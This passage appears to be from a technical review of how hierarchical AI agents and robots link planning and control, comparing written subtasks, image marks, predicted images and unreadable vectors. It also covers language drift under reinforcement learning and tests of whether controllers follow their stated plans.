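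Their evidence that the subgoals are meaningful consists of sample episodes and figures on how often the agent switched subgoals. In one episode, the task was to cool a cup and put it in a cabinet. The agent wrote "find and cool a cup", searched three countertops and picked up a cup. Before cooling it, the agent switched to "cool the cup and put it in a cabinet". After cooling the cup, it switched again, to "put the cooled cup in cabinet". Someone reading these subgoals would have known which object the agent was after but not when the first two skills would end. In another episode, the agent found a knife, cleaned it and put it on a side table, and each subgoal ended when the agent achieved it.

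The words in these episodes have their ordinary meaning, but it is less clear how much they influence the actions. The executor in the game with two buttons had to rely on the message. This model also receives the full task, its recent history and a list of permitted actions, so it could choose the right action even if it ignored the subgoal. A simple test would be to replace "find a knife" with "find a cup" partway through an episode and see whether the agent's actions change. The same question applies to robots that predict their next subtask in words.

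*PilotRL* (2025) also trains a planner and executor jointly, but only in its third stage, after separately improving a language model's ability to write global plans and to follow them.

In *ReMA* (2025), one agent writes strategic instructions for solving mathematics problems and another does the detailed reasoning. Both learn through reinforcement learning, with matching rewards. No published study of such a pair appears to test whether people can predict the second agent's behaviour from the first agent's instructions.

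The best recent evidence on drift concerns the reasoning that a single language model writes before it answers. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, studied models that earn 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. This reward constrains the reasoning no more than the task reward constrains a skill code. Sullivan and Koller prove that reward training sets no upper limit on drift, because the reasoning can move arbitrarily far from human language while the answers stay equally good. Training on worked examples does set a limit, because it penalizes the model for giving the examples' reasoning a low probability.

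The researchers then trained three small models on school mathematics problems, using each method with five random seeds. To measure how readable the reasoning was, they cut it off at different points and had three other language models guess the final answer without seeing the question. For Llama and Gemma, the guesses matched the answer less often after reward training than after training on examples, even between versions that solved about the same number of problems. For Qwen, there was almost no difference.

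Sullivan and Koller think this is because Qwen could already solve many of the problems, and mostly had to learn to stop after giving its answer. Llama and Gemma had to learn something new, and their language changed as they did. Three models are few for such a conclusion, and the readers were language models rather than people. But the experiment confirms that drift can occur in modern language models, not only in the small networks of the older results.

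It also partly fits the *HiPER* episodes. The smaller model there completed only 2.9% of the household tasks before training with the new format, so it had much to learn, but it could presumably already describe fetching and cooling a cup the way people do. A planner for tasks that people have no established words for might not keep to ordinary English as well.

Sullivan and Koller also prove that any limit on drift lowers the highest reward a model could reach. Their measure of drift covers the answers as well as the reasoning. To earn the highest possible reward, a model must put all its probability on the best answer, and that alone counts as unlimited drift. The theorem therefore doesn't show that keeping instructions or reasoning readable has to lower performance, and in Lee and colleagues' translation game the constraints on language improved performance.

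Developers could also test the words during training. *Verifiable Semantics for Agent-to-Agent Communication* (2026) proposes showing two agents the same events and checking whether they apply a term in the same way. The agents then rely only on terms that pass, and repeat the test later in case the meanings have drifted. With fine-tuned language models, this reduced disagreement by 51%. But an instructor and executor that have both reversed "push red" and "push blue" would pass this test, and their instructions would mislead a human reader. To catch this, developers would have to compare an agent with a person, or with a frozen model that still uses the words as people do.

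## Whether robots pay for a readable link between planning and control

A robot that tidies a kitchen has to understand the scene and adjust its grip many times a second. Vision-language models, which take in images and text and usually produce text, are good at understanding scenes but too slow to control a grip. *COMPASS* (Han, Cao and colleagues, 2026) had OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra approve or replace each second of a two-armed robot's movement. When packing fruit into a bag, the robot waited about 25 seconds for each answer and completed 4% of the task in 20 minutes.

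Many current robots have a high-level policy, here called the planner, and a low-level policy, called the controller. In the designs that *Neuro Inspired Robotics* (2026) reviews, the planner is a vision-language model with 1 to 7 billion parameters that plans 7 to 10 times a second, and the controller is a small network that moves the body 120 to 200 times a second. The planner can pass the controller a sentence, a picture, marked points or an unlabelled vector. The review describes choosing among these as a choice between legibility and bandwidth. A person can read and correct a sentence, but it contains little about an object's exact position and nothing about contact or timing. A vector can carry all of this information, but in a form people can't read.

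Most of these robots learn by imitating recordings rather than by maximizing a task reward. Imitation does not determine what a skill code means either, so the same problem arises.

### Passing internal features

NVIDIA's *GR00T N1* (2025) describes a model of that name for humanoid robots. Its planner converts each camera image into 64 vectors and processes them together with the text of the task. The controller receives the activity in the planner's 12th layer rather than a sentence written by the planner. Using this layer gave better results than using the last one and took less time to compute. The controller starts from random values for the next 16 actions and refines them in four steps, using the planner's activity at each step.

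The paper describes the planner and controller as jointly trained end to end, although the language part of the planner stays frozen. The image encoder and the controller adapt to each other to reduce the error in the predicted actions. This training doesn't require the features to stand for a subtask. The frozen part had already learned to relate images to text, so the features aren't arbitrary, but a person looking at them would see only long lists of numbers, updated about ten times a second. The features also don't mark where one skill ends and the next begins.

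NVIDIA's researchers did find some vectors that can be described briefly. They learned these vectors, which encode movement, from videos without recorded actions, and looked for clips with similar codes. One code matched clips of robots and people moving the right arm to the left. But the researchers chose the examples, and GR00T N1 uses these codes as training targets, not as the link between its two parts. *From Video to Control* (2026) warns that such codes can mix the effects of the robot's actions with changes in the viewpoint or background. Similar codes may then correspond to different actions in different settings.

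### Writing the subtask first

Black, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *π0.5*, trained a household robot to write down its next subtask before moving. Given the command "clean the bedroom", it might write "pick up pillow". If c is the command, o the robot's observations, w the words it writes and a its next actions, then

π(a, w|o, c) = π(w|o, c) · π(a|o, w).

The last factor doesn't contain c, so the command can affect the movements only through the written subtask, whereas the language-model agent in *HiPER* could still see the whole task when it chose an action. The π0.5 robot also sees the room, though, and could respond more to what it sees than to the words.

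One network learns planning and control together, but human input constrains the training. People labelled the subtasks in the recordings by hand. Experts also directed the robot through some tasks one subtask at a time, and the network learned from their choices. These labels tie the words to their ordinary use, which leaves less room for their meanings to drift.

Black and colleagues compared several ways of choosing subtasks in mock homes, on four tasks such as making a bed and putting dishes in the sink. The full model did best, beating even a version in which a human expert chose the subtasks. The runner-up was trained to predict subtasks but went straight from the command to the movements when it ran. A version trained without subtask labels did much worse, and one with GPT-4 as the planner did worst.

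Training on the words therefore provided much of their benefit, and writing them out at run time added a little more. Readable subtasks didn't reduce performance here. But no version passed the controller an unlabelled vector, so the experiment can't show whether a vector would have worked better.

### Predicting a future image

In Chen, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *DIAL*, the link is a set of 64 vectors, one for each patch of the camera image. The planner learns to make these vectors, x, match the features that a frozen image encoder will extract from the view 16 steps later. It does this by minimising

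L_world = ‖x − E(o₊₁₆)‖²,

where E is the encoder and o₊₁₆ the later image. The controller compares x with the features of the present image and works out which movements lead from one to the other. If a banana should be in a box 16 steps from now, for example, the vectors for that part of the image should resemble those of a box with a banana in it.

The two parts first learn separately. The planner practises predicting, while the controller practises with the features of the real future image. Then the controller switches to the planner's predictions, and its errors start to change the planner too. The training objective becomes

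L_world + L_action,

where L_action measures the error in the movements. The first term holds the vectors near a real future image, while the second moves them towards whatever helps the controller.

On a real humanoid robot, the separate stage raised average success from 57.5% to 77.5% in familiar situations and from 30.0% to 58.3% in unfamiliar ones. Chen and colleagues explain that without this stage, the controller adapts to the planner's early, meaningless predictions. In the experiments by Kobayashi and colleagues, training both parts together also worked worse than training in stages.

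To interpret the vectors, Chen and colleagues reduced them to three numbers per patch and displayed these as colours. When the task was to pick up a silver phone, the predicted colours resembled those of the real future image and differed from those of the present image around the phone and its destination. Such a picture could show a viewer where the robot's model predicts a change, which is more than GR00T N1's features show. But the evidence is a few examples, and nobody tested whether people could predict the robot's movements from such pictures.

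### Marks on the camera image

A readable link can also be precise about position. The planner in *VP-VLA* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) divides an instruction into subtasks and names the object and destination for each. A second model finds them in the image. The system then draws a crosshair on the object and a box around the destination, and the controller receives this marked image along with the ordinary one. If there are six eggs on the table, an onlooker can see from the crosshair which one the robot will take, which would be unclear from the words "pick up the egg".

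The planner draws new marks whenever the gripper opens or closes, which gives an onlooker a simple rule for when a subtask ends. The rule can fail because a closed gripper doesn't prove that the robot has a secure hold (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026, in *Physical AI*). After a missed grasp, the crosshair could disappear while the egg is still on the table.

Wang and colleagues compared their system with a similar controller that received only the text instruction. In 24 simulated kitchen tasks with 50 trials each, the marks raised success from 48.8% to 53.8%. A real robot arm picked up an egg of the requested colour in 77.1% of trials with marks and 58.3% without. For colours it had not seen in training, the rates were 75.0% with marks and 29.2% without.

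The system with marks also had three things the other lacked: a planner, a model for finding objects, and an extra training objective that made the controller's own vision-language model output the marks' locations. Without this objective, its success rate in simulation was 49.4%, hardly better than with no marks, so most of the gain depended on training the controller to locate the marks.

### What the newest robots use

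Developers haven't settled on one kind of link. Kadam and Parsa report in *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) that a small predictive model gives π0.7, a successor to π0.5, images of its subgoals. *τ0-VLA* (2026) uses words. Its planner generates a subtask at every step, and the controller continues with the current one until the wording changes. *WayTrace* (2026) also uses words to link a general-purpose planner to a model on the robot that predicts a path through a city.

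GR00T still uses vectors to link planning and control. Kadam and Parsa treat the latest version, N1.7, as an update of the published design, which they class among systems that pass features from one network to another. Chen and colleagues note that the previous version, N1.6, also fine-tunes the planner's later layers, so joint training now changes more of the part that learned from language.

Some robots have no separate link between planning and control, because a general model such as GPT-6 Astra writes the control program. A programmer can read the program. According to *Neuro Inspired Robotics*, this approach ranks first among public systems on tasks it has not trained for, with a success rate of about 22%. But if the robot's grip slips, nothing corrects it until the model finishes its next round of reasoning.

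### Comparing the links

*From LLMs to Actions* (2024) argues for vectors with the example of a dance, which would be hard to teach a robot through written steps. Its language model produces a special marker, and the controller receives the model's vector for that marker. In two simulated environments, robots with this link succeeded more often than robots whose planners wrote commands. One of the command-writing planners used the same language model, fine-tuned on the same mixture of data. However, only the system with the vector trained its planner and controller together, so the gain could come from the joint training as well as from the vector. Training also kept the vector close to an encoding of a written description of the goal, which limited what the vector could mean.

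Besides being readable, commands in words let a developer replace the planner without retraining the controller, as long as both use the same language. *Steerable Vision-Language-Action Policies for Embodied Reasoning and Hierarchical Control* (2026) adds that a controller which receives only short commands has less opportunity to learn accidental connections between the overall task and the movements. Kadam and Parsa explain that training a vision-language model jointly with an untrained controller can damage what the model already knows, which is why some developers block the controller's training signal from reaching the model.

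The best controlled comparison is by Han and colleagues, who gave the same plan to the same frozen controller through three different links. The controller was a version of π0.5 fine-tuned on the tasks. The first link was a written prompt that the system updated after each stage. The second was a waypoint above the next object, where the controller took over.

The third link, which they call a task field, gives every possible action a score that is lower when the action suits the plan. In its simplest form, the score is

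V = d²/(2σ²),

where d is the distance from the gripper to its target and σ is a tolerance. Suppose σ is 5 cm and the gripper is 20 cm away, so that V is 8. If the controller proposes a second of movement that ends 15 cm away, V falls to 4.5 and the robot carries it out. If the movement would end 25 cm away, V would rise to 12.5, so the system replaces it with one that lowers the score. Further terms penalise approaching the wrong object or hitting an obstacle. Near the target, the controller moves freely.

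In one task, the robot had to pack objects into a box in a given order. In the other, it had to pack set numbers of fruit and vegetables into a bag. Han and colleagues ran one trial on each of 15 layouts per task. Progress is the average share of the task that the robot completed.

| Link to the controller | Box: successes | Box: progress | Bag: successes | Bag: progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 of 15 | 16.3% | 1 of 15 | 61.5% |
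| Words | 0 of 15 | 15.1% | 0 of 15 | 63.8% |
| Waypoints | 10 of 15 | 75.4% | 4 of 15 | 63.9% |
| Task field | 12 of 15 | 83.3% | 12 of 15 | 95.2% |

The robot did no better with words than with no plan. The difference between waypoints and the task field could be due to chance for the box, but not for the bag, where the controller could drift towards an item the robot had already counted. Readability doesn't explain why words did badly, because a person can also read the task field, which consists of named stages, targets and objects to avoid. The planner checks these against the camera image before the robot moves.

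This result may be specific to the controller, which was trained only on short prompts. The written prompts also listed everything still to be packed, so they may not have made clear which object came next. Han and colleagues also didn't test a vector, which a frozen controller couldn't have used without further training.

Other comparisons don't settle whether a readable link reduces performance. On the same simulated kitchen benchmark, *DIAL* succeeded in 70.2% of trials with its vectors and *VP-VLA* in 53.8% with its marks. But the two systems also have different vision-language models, controllers and training schedules, which could also explain the gap.

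Chen and colleagues kept the vision-language model the same and varied how its prediction reached the controller, with 100 recordings per task. Their own design succeeded in 58.3% of trials. Designs that used the prediction only as a training aid, or passed it along as optional information, succeeded in 47.2% to 51.9%. The form of the link can therefore matter a lot, but every version used vectors. None of these experiments compares words with an unlabelled vector while keeping the data, model size and amount of joint training the same, so it is unknown whether a readable link lowers the success rate, or by how much.

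### Whether the controller follows the words

A written subtask misleads people if the robot does something else. In *Do What You Say*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a model to alternate between writing plans and acting. On familiar simulated tasks, its plans were correct every time, and most failures came from movements that didn't follow the plan. In one example, the plan was to pick up the soup, but the robot grasped the cream cheese.

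As a remedy, the researchers had the model propose several sequences of actions, simulated the outcome of each, and used a vision-language model to pick the one that best matched the plan. This raised success by 8% on familiar tasks and by up to 20% on unfamiliar ones. Evidently, the correct movement was often among those the model could produce. But the method needs a reliable way to predict outcomes, which is much easier in a simulation than in a real kitchen.

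Failures like these could mean that a controller ignores the instruction, or that it tries to follow it and fails. To find out which, one has to change the instruction and keep the scene the same. Wang and colleagues cite two sets of tests, LIBERO-PRO and LIBERO-Plus, in which replacing the instruction with gibberish barely affected performance. The models had probably learned to recognise the task from the scene. Someone reading the instructions would have predicted the robot's behaviour correctly until the robot was given a different instruction in the same scene.

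The results for π0.5 are more encouraging. Black and colleagues asked the robot to pick up particular objects from a kitchen counter, and it chose the right one more often as they increased the number of places in its training data from 3 to 104. Controllers can thus learn to follow words more closely, though in this test the words came from people, not from the robot's own planner.

*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) distinguishes reasoning that improves performance from reasoning that reflects how the model decides. In a self-driving model, written reasoning that people rated more highly did not consistently come with better driving paths. The researchers trained the model further to make its reasoning reflect its decisions, which made it 1.6 times as responsive as a leading rival to rare situations they had constructed.

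The test suggested for *HiPER*, swapping one written subtask for another, would also suit these robots, and it works for vectors as well as text. If the fetching robot is about to pick up a red cup, a researcher can replace the current vector with the one the planner produces when someone asks for the blue cup beside it. That would show whether the vector controls the choice of cup, but a person would still have to work out what else it contains.

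Designers can also have the system check each subtask as it ends. In *Hierarchical Vision Language Action Model Using Success and Failure Demonstrations*, Park, Yoon and colleagues (2025) treat a written subgoal such as "pick up spoon" as an option in the formal sense. Their planner also writes a description of the scene it expects afterwards, and the robot moves on to the next subgoal if the real scene matches. A reader then knows what the robot will attempt and what should be true when it stops.

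The task field enforces the plan during the movement. In another of Han and colleagues' tasks, the robot had to put earphones that looked nearly identical into the right cases. Over 15 trials, the field rejected 62 proposed movements towards an earbud of the same colour from the wrong set, and successes rose from 3 to 11. An onlooker could rely on the plan to predict which earbud the robot would approach, even though the controller alone often chose the wrong one. Once the gripper is close, the controller again decides how to grasp the earbud, and the plan no longer helps predict the movement.
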